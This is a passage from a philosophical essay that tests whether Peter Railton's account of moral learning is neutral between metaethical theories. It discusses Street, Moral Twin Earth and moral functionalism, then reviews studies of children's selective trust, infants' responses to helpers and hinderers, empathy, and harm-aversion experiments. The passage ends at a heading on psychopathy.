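| Naturalist realism | it matches a natural fact, such as what serves everyone's interests | the norm damages those interests | feedback depends on who can protest |
| Non-naturalist realism | it matches an irreducible truth about reasons | careful reflection overturns it | outcomes as evidence for basic truths |
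| Kantian constructivism | every rational agent is committed to it | nobody could will the principle for everyone | the roles of reward and sympathy |
| Humean constructivism | it survives scrutiny by the learner's other values | it clashes with values the learner holds more firmly | impartiality |
| Expressivism | the new attitude improves on the old, as judged from within a moral outlook | the attitude rests on ignorance or prejudice | success as accurate representation |
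| Relativism | it fits the relevant standard | the learner has misread the standard | learning what one's community ignores |
| Pragmatism | it helps people solve the problems of living together | the problems persist or get worse | impartiality as something experience tests |
| Error theory | it only removes a false moral belief | it claims that something is morally required | the word "learning" |

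### Railton's own realism

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, sets out a naturalist theory that begins with what is good for one person. Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is an imaginary version of Lonnie who has the same character but knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances. If we asked Lonnie-Plus what he would want to drink in Lonnie's place, he would choose clear liquids. Railton concludes that Lonnie has an "objective interest" in clear liquids. The facts about Lonnie's body make this true, and Lonnie-Plus only helps us identify it.

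Lonnie can learn what is good for him without any of this theory. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he buys several bottles of 7-Up because the taste reminds him of home, and he feels much better the next morning. After a few more trips like this, he starts to want clear drinks whenever he falls ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. It meets Railton's two conditions for realism about any subject. The facts must be independent of what anyone thinks about them, and they must affect people in ways that shape what those people think and do.

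He then extends the account to morality. An act or practice is right, roughly, to the extent that fully informed people would approve of it if they counted the interests of everyone affected equally. A society that disregards one group's interests builds up a potential for unrest, even if all its members believe it is just. If the group can organise, it may force the society to give those interests more weight. Railton's examples include revolts against feudalism and campaigns for the vote, civil rights and collective bargaining. On this account, Martin has learned something moral if accepting gay people better serves the interests of everyone affected. The old norm would be mistaken because of the harm it did to gay people, even if nobody noticed that harm.

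Railton also thinks moral history fits his theory, though he admits his account of it is sketchy. Moral concern has widened from the tribe towards the species, and people increasingly justify norms by their effects on human interests. Prohibitions on aggression and theft developed early and firmly, as he would expect, since almost everyone can harm others in these ways and benefits from the rules. Norms about slavery, caste and the position of women lagged because the people who gained from these arrangements had far more power than those who suffered under them.

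The theory clearly defines what would make a moral lesson correct, but the feedback people are supposed to learn it from is often missing or misleading. Lonnie's stomach reacts to the milk whatever his social position, but a group's suffering may change nothing if the group cannot organise. Railton acknowledges that plantation slavery lasted for hundreds of years, and that children and future generations cannot press their own claims. Slaveholders who lost their slaves were discontented too, so discontent alone does not show whose interests a society has counted too little.

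The 1986 paper also contains an early version of the neutrality claim. Railton first says that moral norms express what is rational from a social point of view, and he notes that a utilitarian, a Kantian or even a non-cognitivist could accept this. They can accept it because he has not yet said what rationality is. Once he explains it as the efficient pursuit of people's good, he grants that his argument "presupposes and purports to defend a particular substantive moral theory". His later account of moral learning returns to features that rival theorists share and leaves out this explanation of rationality. This makes the account more neutral, but we can no longer use it to determine which lessons are correct.

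### Truths that experience might not test

Railton reports in the interview that he and Derek Parfit, one of the best-known non-naturalists, agreed that pain is bad because of what it is like, and that nothing else could make it bad if its natural features did not. They disagreed about the concept of badness, which Parfit thought no purely natural description could capture. Railton compares this to biology, where every organism consists of particles but nobody can translate "organism" into the language of particle physics.

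For a non-naturalist, Martin learns that a fact he took to count against a relationship does not, and he is right if that is a truth about reasons. But it is hard to see how his experience could have shown him this. Many non-naturalists are rationalists, who think that we know basic moral truths by reason alone. A child may learn that three and two make five by counting pebbles. But if she once counted six, she would conclude that she had miscounted or that someone had added a pebble, because the pebbles were never evidence for the sum. Rationalists likewise think that no experience could count against the principle that suffering gives us a reason to relieve it, and therefore that no experience supports it.

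Railton points out that his own naturalism and the philosopher Peter Singer's rationalism lead to much the same practical results. So the two agree about morality, but they may still disagree about learning. A rationalist can give experience a large role. People may need to suffer before they understand what suffering is, and they need experience to find out who is suffering and what would help. Meeting someone unlike themselves may also prompt them to think harder. Martin's change could involve all of these, and he may have believed all along that there is nothing wrong with a loving relationship that harms nobody.

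Rationalists cannot accept that a surprising outcome tests a basic principle. Suppose a girl expects a joke to amuse her brother and it makes him cry. She learns something about her brother from the prediction error, but not that his tears matter. Most everyday moral learning probably consists of lessons about people and situations, so this disagreement does not affect most of the research. It does affect the claim that someone could acquire a morality from experience alone, without innate principles.

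### Street's evolutionary dilemma

Even if reason gives us the basic principles, we may wonder why creatures like us would reason towards the true ones. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Creatures drawn to feed their young would have left more descendants than creatures drawn towards danger. She claims that selection shaped simple tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help those who have helped it, and that our considered moral judgements would have been very different without them. She does not claim that genes determine those judgements.

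Realists, as Street defines them, believe in moral truths that do not depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes. They have to say how those truths relate to natural selection's influence on our values. If there is no relation, most of our values are probably mistaken, unless selection happened to push us towards the truth by a remarkable coincidence. The alternative is that our ancestors survived partly because they could perceive moral truths. Street rejects this "tracking" account because there is a simpler explanation. Parents who felt that they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not the feeling was correct. The simpler explanation also accounts for why we tend to treat outsiders worse, which realists can hardly explain by saying that outsiders deserve worse treatment.

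Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, replies that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. Railton's work on learning suggests a different answer, that moral knowledge could be a by-product of inherited general abilities to model the world. Those abilities let people do astrophysics, although selection never favoured astrophysicists. Street considers this kind of reply and asks how the general ability is related to moral truth. If it is unrelated, she thinks it would be a fluke that it produced something as specialised as moral insight, much as if the eye had arisen as a by-product of something else.

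Street's comparison with the eye seems too strong, because the ability may not be specialised. A child who can model what will make a ball roll can use similar methods to model what will hurt her brother. But Street can reply that knowing what will hurt him doesn't explain how the child knows she has a reason not to hurt him, if that is a further truth.

A naturalist will say that an act's wrongness consists in natural facts, such as the hurt it causes, and is not a further truth. Street answers that people rely on their existing moral judgements to decide which natural facts wrongness consists in. Natural selection influenced those judgements as well, so the dilemma also applies to naturalism.

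She adds that any good causal explanation of our values, evolutionary or not, raises the dilemma if it is far-reaching and makes no mention of independent moral truths. This is awkward for realists who study moral learning. If psychologists could fully explain Martin's change by his friendships and his capacity for sympathy, they would not need to mention moral facts. Railton can respond that moral facts, as he understands them, do explain things. For example, the disregard of a group's interests helps explain why its members rebel, even before they think of their treatment as unjust.

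Street's argument may not apply to all of Railton's theory. His account of individual good makes a person's good depend on their attitudes. If Ann, fully informed, would want herself to want a long life, then a long life is part of her good, and it would stop being part of her good if her attitudes changed enough. Street therefore classes this account as antirealist, and her dilemma does not threaten it. But Railton's account of rightness adds that everyone's interests count equally. If that is true whatever anyone's attitudes are, Railton needs to explain how people came to know it.

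Street and Railton are also closer on pain than one might expect from their labels. Street points out that some patients, after certain drugs or operations, report that they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it, and she concludes that the badness of pain depends partly on the sufferer's reaction. In the interview, Railton similarly says that people enjoy the burn of hot sauce, and that value lies in the relation between a person and a sensation. A realist can accept this too, because the badness of pain can depend on our disliking it without depending on what we believe about it.

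### What constructivists gain and lose

Street avoids the dilemma by making the truth about what we have reason to do depend on our values. People start with values that come from evolution, upbringing and other causes. On the constructivist view she sketches, a judgement about a person's reasons is true if it would survive once that person had brought all their values into balance. This dependence explains why our values resemble the truth about our reasons.

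People can still make mistakes on this view. A man who thinks he has reason to treat outsiders worse is wrong if he would give up the idea after testing it against his other values. Martin has learned something if he already cared about fairness and kindness and those values counted against his disapproval. But a bigot might know the facts and have values that fit together perfectly, so that nothing he cares about gives him a reason to change. A Humean constructivist, who thinks that reasons depend on whatever values a person happens to have, must say that this bigot has made no mistake. If a blow to the head made him impartial, he would come closer to meeting Railton's criteria, but by his earlier standards he would have learned nothing.

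Kantian constructivists try to rule out this result by arguing that some values are built into rational agency, so the bigot has them whether he recognises it or not. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, and is then committed to valuing it in others. On this view, a lesson is correct if every rational agent is committed to it, and agents can detect an error by finding that they cannot will their principle for everyone. If the argument works, this theory supports impartiality more firmly than any other in the table. Many philosophers doubt that acting for reasons commits anyone to so much.

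Kantians also give the usual mechanisms of learning a smaller role. If a boy stops hitting his sister because her crying upsets him, he has gained a useful inclination. A strict Kantian will say that he has not yet understood his duty, because he might hit her again if her crying stopped bothering him. He needs experience to know what hurts her and what she needs, but neither his sympathy nor the results of his acts can establish the principle that he should respect her. Railton counts Kantians among those who can accept his framework, and he is right about the shared criteria, but they are likely to resist his suggestion that sympathy and feedback can produce moral understanding on their own.

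### Attitudes, standards and problems

Expressivists think moral judgements express attitudes, so they seem even less likely to accept that Martin has learned a moral truth. But Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have tried to show that expressivists can say most of what realists say. According to Blackburn, we can recognise defects in our own moral sensibility, such as ignorance, prejudice and lack of imagination, and admire people who are free of them. When someone says "I may be wrong about this", she allows that someone with a better sensibility might respond differently. Gibbard, who understands moral judgements as accepting norms or making plans, similarly notes that we trust some states of mind more than others. For instance, we trust what we decide when calm and well informed more than what we decide in a rage.

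Martin's old attitude depended on stereotypes, and he now disapproves of forming attitudes that way. An expressivist who shares that disapproval can say that his sensibility has improved. She can even say that he has learned a truth, if calling a moral claim true is just another way of affirming it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* mentions this use of "true", but assumes that moral knowledge requires a belief that represents how things are.

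An expressivist can accept the causal half of Railton's causal/evaluative model, which represents what leads to what and can be accurate or inaccurate. She will treat the evaluative half as a set of attitudes, which can be better or worse but do not represent anything. Calling one attitude better than another is itself a moral judgement. If a sadist becomes crueller and regards this as an improvement, she will say that he is wrong, judging him by her own moral outlook. Expressivists don't see this as a defect, because they think nobody can judge moral progress from outside their own moral outlook.

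Relativists can use the word "true" in its ordinary sense, but they hold that moral truth depends on a standard. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who defends the veiling of women in public and someone from another culture who objects to it. A relativist can say that both know what is acceptable in their own culture. But if Martin's town still condemns homosexuality when he changes his mind, a simple relativist must say that he is now mistaken. Durkheim's view has the same problem. More careful relativists accept that a community can misunderstand its own deeper values, so a reformer can be right before others agree. On this view, Martin would have learned what his town's commitment to fairness required.

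Pragmatism fits the framework best on learning from results. Dewey treated moral ideas as hypotheses that people test by living by them. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher describes ethics as a social technology that early humans invented to deal with the trouble their limited altruism kept causing in their small groups. Ethics progresses when it does this better, and Kitcher explains moral truth in terms of the rules that last as progress continues. On this view, Martin's old attitude failed because it caused fear and conflict and solved nothing.

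But people disagree about which outcomes count as solutions. A town could end its conflict over homosexuality by driving out its gay residents, and the people who remained might live together peacefully. A pragmatist will object that this solves the problem only for those who remained. Railton expects pragmatists to require any solution to be impartial. If they do, they cannot also use experience to test impartiality, because they have already used impartiality to decide which experiences count as success. The encyclopedia raises a related worry, that knowing how to live well together may not amount to knowing moral truths.

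### Moral Twin Earth

Suppose two communities learn in the same way but from different experiences, and end up with different moralities. A thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons makes this a problem for naturalist realists. It is modelled on Hilary Putnam's story about a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The people there call that liquid "water", but they do not disagree with us about water, because their word has a different meaning.

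*Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains that naturalists need an account of how moral words come to refer to natural properties. Perhaps "right" refers to whatever property regulates our practices of praise and blame. Suppose that on Earth this property is maximising happiness. Moral Twin Earth is very like Earth, except that a different property regulates praise and blame, such as conformity to certain duties. An Earthling says it is right to break a promise in order to make more people happy, and a Twin Earthling says it is not. On the naturalist's account, they are talking about different properties, so both claims may be true. Yet they seem to disagree about whether to break the promise. Levy's *Moore on Twin Earth* also describes the argument as based on this intuition of real disagreement.

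Two children, one on each planet, could start with the same capacities for sympathy, generalisation and learning from error. They would hear different judgements, see people praised for different acts, and come to apply "right" as the adults around them do. Both can satisfy Railton's six criteria, at least loosely, since one moral code resembles utilitarianism and the other resembles Kant's ethics. Neither need ever have an experience that contradicts what she has learned. If success means tracking the property that regulates the local use of "right", both children have succeeded completely. That is hard to believe if they are giving conflicting answers to the same question.

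Naturalists can reply that the story leaves out too much, and that filling in the details would reveal either that one planet had made a factual mistake or that the two peoples really were discussing different things. Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, considers an extension of the argument to theories that explain moral value by human responses. He argues that this extension fails against similar accounts of more basic notions, such as harm and benefit, which a moral theory could then build on. This helps Railton, who makes harm and benefit central to morality. It is hard to imagine interpreting a people who called broken legs a benefit. But the two planets can agree about what harms people and still disagree about whether preventing harm justifies breaking a promise.

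Railton's theory may be a less direct target, because *Moral Realism* offers its definitions as reforms, which we should accept if they are clear and useful. But philosophers on Twin Earth could propose different reforms that suited their practice equally well. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* reports that many philosophers think the objection is fatal to every version of naturalist realism it applies to, but offers naturalists a way out. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the argument against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to debunk the intuitions behind it.

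Other metaethicists would judge the two children differently. A non-naturalist will say that at least one of them has learned a falsehood, although she could not have discovered this from her experience. A relativist will say that both have learned the truth about their own standard. An expressivist on Earth can easily explain the disagreement as a clash of attitudes about what to do, and will side with the child whose attitudes she shares. Street describes a similar pair of communities that use "good" for different things because their attitudes differ. She says that unless some standard is independent of both sets of attitudes, neither community can properly accuse the other of a mistake. The two children learned by the same process and met the same criteria, but one, both or neither can count as successful, depending on the metaethical theory.

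### Defining "right" by shared platitudes

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, also begin with what people share, but use it to say what moral words mean. They call the ordinary body of moral belief "folk morality" and divide its claims into three kinds. Input clauses connect ordinary descriptions to moral ones, as in "killing is typically wrong". Internal role clauses connect moral terms to each other, as in "what is best is always permissible". Output clauses connect moral beliefs to behaviour, as in "people who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians".

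To define "right", they take all these clauses as one long sentence, T, and replace each moral word with a variable. The result says that some set of properties stands in the relations that folk morality describes. An act is right if it has the property that fills the place of "right" in this structure. In symbols:

y is right if and only if (∃x₁)…(∃xₙ)[y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

Here xᵢ is the variable that replaced "right". The definition now contains no moral words, much as we could define a referee, without using the word "referee", as whoever enforces the rules, stops play and sends players off. It does not specify which property fills the role of xᵢ, so a utilitarian may think it is maximising happiness and a Kantian may think it is something else.

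On this account, a learner is correct to call an act right if the act has the property that fills the role. Railton's shared criteria lack such a success condition. The account also gives a plausible description of what children learn. Parents point out examples of kind and cruel acts, show how one moral judgement leads to another, and make clear how they expect someone who judges an act wrong to behave. The account also explains why philosophers argue as they do. Critics of utilitarianism object that it allows the punishment of innocent people, or that it demands too much. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could answer every objection of this kind, they would have won the argument.

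Folk morality contains prejudices and contradictions, so a definition based on it as it stands might have made Martin's old belief true. Jackson and Pettit therefore base their definition on "mature folk morality", the theory people would converge on after giving up the parts they rightly came to reject. The definition then depends on what "mature" and "rightly" mean. If mature folk morality is whatever people end up believing, a society could come to accept cruelty and thereby make it right. If it is what people would believe after learning well, we need to know what learning well is before we can use the definition. A moral functionalist can answer that reasoning and evidence guide the process, but Humean constructivists and rationalists disagree about how much reasoning and evidence can settle.

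Their definition also assumes that moral claims describe things, which expressivists deny, and that we can specify moral properties without moral words, which non-naturalists deny. It assumes considerable agreement too. Jackson and Pettit allow that people may end up with several mature moralities, in which case moral words would differ somewhat in meaning and some apparent disagreements would be merely verbal. This resembles Moral Twin Earth, and Freiman's *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* lists analytical moral functionalism among the theories that the thought experiment threatens. Railton avoids these problems because he does not claim that his criteria define "right", but for the same reason he cannot use them to show that a learner's moral belief is true.

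### Accepting the process but not the lesson

Moral functionalism does not guarantee that anything is right, because there may be no property that fills the role. Error theorists think none does. J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that moral claims assume the existence of objective values unlike anything else we know of. Richard Joyce argues that these claims assume a kind of authority over everyone, whatever their desires, that nothing has. Horgan and Timmons pressed another of Mackie's objections in *Troubles on moral twin earth* (1992), that if natural facts bring moral facts with them, realists should be able to explain why.

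An error theorist can accept every psychological claim in Railton's framework. Martin now knows more about gay people, finds it easier to imagine their lives, and treats like cases alike. The error theorist can also agree that Martin has dropped a false moral belief. He used to think homosexuality was wrong, and on the simplest error theory nothing is wrong. But if Martin then concludes that persecuting gay people is wrong, he has replaced one false belief with another and learned no positive moral truth. Joyce recommends that we keep using moral language as a helpful fiction, so he could regard Martin's new outlook as a better fiction than the old one.

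Jackson and Pettit think we can avoid error theory by being less strict about meaning. When physicists discovered that atoms could be split, they stopped requiring atoms to be unsplittable rather than concluding that atoms did not exist. Similarly, if no property has all the authority that people attribute to rightness, we can let "right" refer to a property that comes close enough. They point out that Mackie devoted the second half of his book to moral questions, which suggests he thought something came close. An error theorist can reply that objective authority was the whole point of calling an act right, and that anyone who uses the word without it is talking about something else. Railton doesn't need to win this argument, because his claim of common ground makes an exception for the sceptic.

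### How much neutrality survives

Railton's account of the moral learning process is almost entirely neutral between metaethical theories if we take it as psychology. Realists, expressivists and error theorists can all accept that people model other minds, generalise from cases and revise their expectations. Rationalists and Kantians can accept this too, as long as they don't also have to accept that the process justifies basic moral principles.

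The shared criteria are neutral in the weaker sense that all these philosophers can use them to describe moral thinking, even though they disagree about why anyone should meet them. A Kantian, for example, thinks impartiality binds every rational agent. A Humean constructivist thinks it binds only people whose own values support it, and an expressivist regards her commitment to it as one more moral attitude. An error theorist may see it as a rule of a useful practice that has no authority.

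No account of success is neutral between metaethical theories. Most of these philosophers can agree that Martin's outlook improved, because he replaced stereotypes with knowledge and came to treat like cases alike. Researchers can study many such cases without choosing a metaethical theory. But they would need a further standard to say that the child on Earth learned morality better than the child on Twin Earth, because neither the learning process nor these shared criteria provide one.

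## Modelling other agents and caring about them

Most metaethicists can accept Railton's account of learning as psychology, so the account depends largely on whether that psychology is right. A moral learner needs an accurate model of other people, including what they want, what they know and what would hurt them. She also has to care about them, since a con man can model his victims accurately without caring about them. Railton thinks ordinary children acquire this understanding and concern without an innate moral faculty and without waiting for adults to teach them rules. He traces the modelling to abilities that humans share with rats.

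### From mazes to people

In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way by using "cognitive maps" and not just by repeating habits. Neuroscientists have since watched such maps form. As Railton describes it, an animal learning a maze combines information from vision, touch, movement and the direction of its head to build two kinds of representation. A perspectival representation locates things relative to the animal, so the food is ahead and to the left. A non-perspectival representation locates them relative to each other, so the food is in the north-east corner. Only the perspectival representation has to change when the rat moves or turns. The rat still needs it, because it can't use the map without knowing where it is on it.

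The map is most useful when something goes wrong. If a rat chooses one arm of a maze and does not hear the click of the food tray opening, activity in its map can spread down the other arm, and the rat turns back. A rat that had learned only "go left here" would have no map to use. When the rat rests, the activity concentrates on parts of the maze it has visited less often, which suggests that it is filling in gaps in the map rather than rehearsing its habits.

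Foraging animals also represent what is worth having. Recordings from single neurons indicate that the animals track the size of a reward separately from its risk, then combine the two to compare options. A monkey could represent one tree as rich but dangerous and another as poor but safe. In the abstract of his talk *Moral Learning as a Fundamental Cognitive Capacity*, Railton asks whether the same general-purpose abilities might underlie much of moral thought.

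Human infants depend on other people for almost everything, so they need to predict people more than anything else. A self-centred model predicts people badly. A boy who wants the red cup will keep misjudging his sister, who wants the blue one, if he considers only his own wants. He does better if he represents her goals, her beliefs and what she enjoys. Railton gives the example of a child who is currently favoured by an adult who plays favourites. If she recorded only the benefit to herself, she would conclude that the adult is generous. But favourites change, so she needs to notice the favouritism.

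Railton then argues that a model good enough to predict people will come close to meeting the six criteria. It corrects for the child's own position and applies what she learns about one person to similar people. It treats like cases alike, since otherwise her predictions would conflict. It has some independence from authority, because a dog may bite even if her father says it is friendly. It guides what she thinks and does. Because people pursue what is good for them and avoid what hurts, it has to represent benefits and harms as those people experience them.

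This is a good argument about prediction, but it uses "impartial" in two senses. A map is impartial because it represents every place in the same way, even if the rat only cares about the food. Moral impartiality concerns how much other people's interests count in deciding what to do. A poker player needs an excellent non-perspectival model of his opponents' hopes and fears to win their money, and a torturer needs to know what hurts his victim as the victim feels it. The need to predict people can therefore explain how a child learns about harm, but not why harm to others should matter to her for its own sake. Railton acknowledges that his hypothesis needs more direct evidence that infants spontaneously evaluate other agents and that these evaluations motivate them non-instrumentally.

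### Whom children trust

The best evidence that children keep track of other people's qualities concerns how much those people know. In the standard experiment, a child watches two adults name familiar objects. One calls a ball a ball, and the other calls it a shoe. The adults then give different names to an object the child has never seen, and the child chooses whom to believe.

*Trust in Testimony*, an early version, tested three- and four-year-olds. Those who could consistently identify the unreliable adult went on to learn new words from the other one. Koenig and Harris then ran three experiments with 119 preschoolers. In the first, four-year-olds predicted which adult would be right in future and preferred to learn from her, but three-year-olds did not. Both age groups trusted a speaker who knew the answer over one who did not.

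Children can also weigh accuracy against affection when deciding whom to trust. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, compared a familiar teacher with another informant. Four- and five-year-olds trusted the teacher more after she had been the more accurate informant and less after she had been the less accurate one, with the drop in trust especially marked among the five-year-olds. Railton's argument predicts this sort of correction for one's own attachments.

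*Children's Selective Trust* (Tong, Wang and Li, 2019) collected studies in which the median effect for believing the accurate informant was 0.61 standard deviations at age three and 0.96 at age four. Psychologists usually count 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. When the informants also differed in social traits, the median effect fell to −0.17, so the preference for accuracy disappeared. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2019), a set of meta-analyses covering 88 experiments, found that children aged four to six consistently chose a knowledgeable but unpleasant informant over a pleasant but less knowledgeable one, while three-year-olds did not reliably do so.

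Young children can also be very gullible. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an experimenter misled three-year-olds about where she had hidden a sticker. They soon learned to search elsewhere when she placed an arrow on the empty location, but they kept believing her when she told them aloud that the sticker was there.

Psychologists disagree about what explains the successes. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) note that children expect nice people to be knowledgeable and knowledgeable people to be nice, which looks more like a crude overall impression than a causal model. However, they also report that from the age of three, children who have met one person good at naming toys and another good at fixing them will ask the namer for a word and take a broken toy to the fixer. If a single rich model of people produced all these choices, a child who did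 well on one task should tend to do well on others. *Savvy or haphazard?* reports tests of this on 176 children aged three to six. Their scores on different tasks were mostly uncorrelated, and their understanding of other minds did not predict their score on any task. The tasks may be unreliable measures of individual children, but the results do not support a single underlying model.

By about age four, children judge informants partly by what they have said and done, even when this counts against someone the children like. Railton accepts that this evidence cannot settle the question about motives, because knowing whom to trust is usually useful.

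### Helpers and hinderers

Researchers hoped puppet shows would reveal what infants care about apart from their own advantage, since infants gain nothing when a puppet reaches the top of a hill. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with large eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the infants both characters. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 of the six-month-olds reached for the helper.

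Hamlin and her colleagues also reported similar preferences in other scenes. After seeing a puppet drop its ball, five-month-olds reached for the character that had returned the ball over one that had taken it away, and three-month-olds looked more at the one that had returned it. By eight months, infants preferred a puppet that hindered a hinderer to one that helped the hinderer, as though they excused a deserved punishment. Railton drew on these studies to argue that infants evaluate other agents spontaneously and care about more than their own advantage.

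The largest attempt to repeat the hill experiment, known as ManyBabies 4, appeared in 2024 as *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents followed the same procedure, registered in advance. They tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Only 49.34 per cent preferred the helper, as we would expect if they had chosen at random. In a control condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, about 56 per cent preferred the character that pushed it up, which was also not reliably different from chance.

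Samples of this size would almost certainly have revealed a preference as strong as the one in 2007. A weaker preference might exist, or might appear only under conditions that researchers do not yet know how to reproduce. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, acknowledge this result and four earlier papers with failed replications, but point to meta-analytic estimates that include the failures and still show an overall preference for prosocial characters. They also tested 141 infants over video calls, using the scene with the dropped ball. Infants looked more at a character that always helped than at one that always hindered. The evidence for this preference was doubtful when a character acted out of pattern once after four consistent acts, and the preference disappeared when the odd act came first. Real people rarely behave so consistently,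 so this would be an unreliable basis for judging them.

A separate problem is what a preference for helpers would mean. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked what 14- and 15-month-old infants expect a helper to do next. They ran four experiments with 52 infants each and treated longer looking as a sign of surprise. In one experiment, infants saw one character help a yellow ball push a boulder uphill and another push it back down. Later, a wall blocked the ball's way. Infants looked for an average of 20.9 seconds when the former hinderer moved the wall and 17.2 seconds when the former helper did, so they apparently expected the helper to keep helping the ball. But when a new character needed the wall moved, the averages were 19.4 and 19.6 seconds, so infants did not seem to expect the helper to help strangers.

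In one experiment, a helper could help A, B or C. It chose B over A and C over B, and helped each equally often. Infants then saw it choose between A and C for the first time, and looked longer when it chose A. They seem to have worked out how much the helper cared about each of the others. Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants treat helping as evidence of a relationship, and found no sign that they also treat it as evidence of good character. Pepe and colleagues allow that infants might infer good character after seeing someone help many different recipients. Woo and colleagues cite other studies in which infants did extend their expectations to new recipients.

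This evidence supports Railton's claim about modelling fairly well. An infant who can rank how much one stranger cares about others is using a model that is not centred on herself, and she is learning about favouritism, which Railton thought children needed to understand. But his evidence that infants are drawn to good conduct for its own sake is much weaker than it seemed in 2016. Infants may not prefer helpers at all, and if they do, it might be because loyal characters make useful friends.

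The failure may even help Railton with one of his other aims. If babies of three or five months reliably preferred helpers, they would have had little time to learn to do so, and Hamlin proposed that the preference might be innate. An account that relies on general-purpose learning allows moral preferences to appear later, but it then needs evidence from older children that they do.

### Distress and concern

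Empathic distress is feeling bad because someone else feels bad, as when a baby hears another baby crying and starts crying too. Empathic concern is a wish for the other person to be better off. The two can lead to different behaviour when the situation is easy to escape. Someone distressed by a crying child can get relief by leaving the room, but leaving won't satisfy someone who wants the child to be comforted. Railton cites experiments in which adults more prone to empathic distress were more likely to distance themselves emotionally, and to withdraw when helping demanded more of them.

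Immanuel Kant thought of sympathy largely as distress. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he argued that if a man comes to share a friend's pain that he cannot relieve, two people suffer instead of one, and nobody can have a duty to add to suffering. If Kant was right about the psychology, people who help out of sympathy do so to relieve their own discomfort. Their concern for others would then be instrumental, and would fail the last of Railton's criteria.

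David Hume thought that people could care directly about another person's suffering. Cynics argue that because people feel better after helping a stranger, they must have helped in order to feel better. Hume replied that the end of a stranger's pain pleases a helper only if she already wanted it to end. Feeling good afterwards is therefore no evidence of selfishness, though this argument does not prove that anyone helps unselfishly. It also does not answer Kant's complaint that even sincere sympathy is uneven. People respond more strongly to a child in the room than to a thousand children abroad, so sympathy may need to be corrected by principle.

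Measurements of adults' brain responses favour Hume only slightly. A distress-like reaction to another person's pain begins within 60 to 400 milliseconds, and responses associated with taking the other's perspective follow at about 330 to 420 milliseconds. Railton compares the first reaction to an alarm. Fear directs our attention to a snake rather than to our own racing heart, and empathic distress similarly directs it to the person in pain. But a frightened person watches the snake for their own sake, so we can't tell whose welfare attention serves from where it is directed.

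Studies of children give better evidence. According to Railton, infants of nine or ten months are beginning to respond to others' distress with signs of caring, where before they mostly became upset themselves. Early in the second year they try to find out what is wrong, and they help even when nobody rewards or encourages them. Young children also console the victim of a moral offence who shows no distress, so they cannot be catching the victim's feelings. A child might still become upset by imagining how the victim feels, but comforting the victim would be a roundabout way to relieve that feeling when she could just think about something else.

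### Paying to spare a stranger

In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (2014), Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues tried to measure adults' concern for others in money. They paired people anonymously and randomly chose one of each pair to make the decisions. The decider chose between options that combined different amounts of money with different numbers of painful electric shocks. The decider always received the money, but the shocks went to the decider in some trials and to the stranger in others. Sometimes the decider could pay to reduce the number of shocks, and sometimes they could profit by increasing it.

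*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* explains that the best-fitting model of these choices gave each decider one level of harm aversion for their own pain and another for the stranger's. In a simple form, the value of accepting more shocks for more money is

value = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

where κ (kappa) is the level of harm aversion, from 0 to 1. Suppose a man can earn £4 more by accepting 10 more shocks. If his κ for his own pain is 0.25, the value is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and he takes the deal. If his κ for the stranger's pain is 0.35, the same offer is worth 2.6 − 3.5 = −0.9, and he refuses it. Most participants showed this pattern, giving up more money to reduce a stranger's pain than to reduce their own.

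Since the stranger was anonymous, the deciders could not have expected gratitude or a favour in return. The result is therefore good evidence of non-instrumental motivation, though it may not be evidence of concern for the stranger's welfare. Someone who cared about pain wherever it occurred would have no obvious reason to mind a stranger's shock more than her own. People may instead dislike profiting from harm they cause, which is also a moral motive but concerns the kind of act they perform rather than the other person's welfare.

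Later experiments make this reading more plausible. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, 2017) replicated the original effect, but found that people were less willing to accept shocks when the money would go to someone else than when they would keep it, a pattern the paper calls "egoistically biased altruism". *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* reports that the extra concern for strangers nearly disappears when people decide whether to accept shocks to avoid losing money rather than to gain it. A dose of the hormone oxytocin restored the effect and made people more likely to see the task as harming others. The stranger's pain is the same in all these versions, so something other than its badness must explain the differences.

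*Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* describes an online version with imaginary shocks. Participants chose fewer shocks and less money in 46 per cent of trials when a stranger would suffer, and in 37 per cent when they would suffer themselves. So even when a stranger would suffer, they chose more shocks and more money in most trials. Most people give strangers' pain some weight, which is all that Railton's criterion requires, but often not enough to give up the money.

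### Psychopathy as a test case

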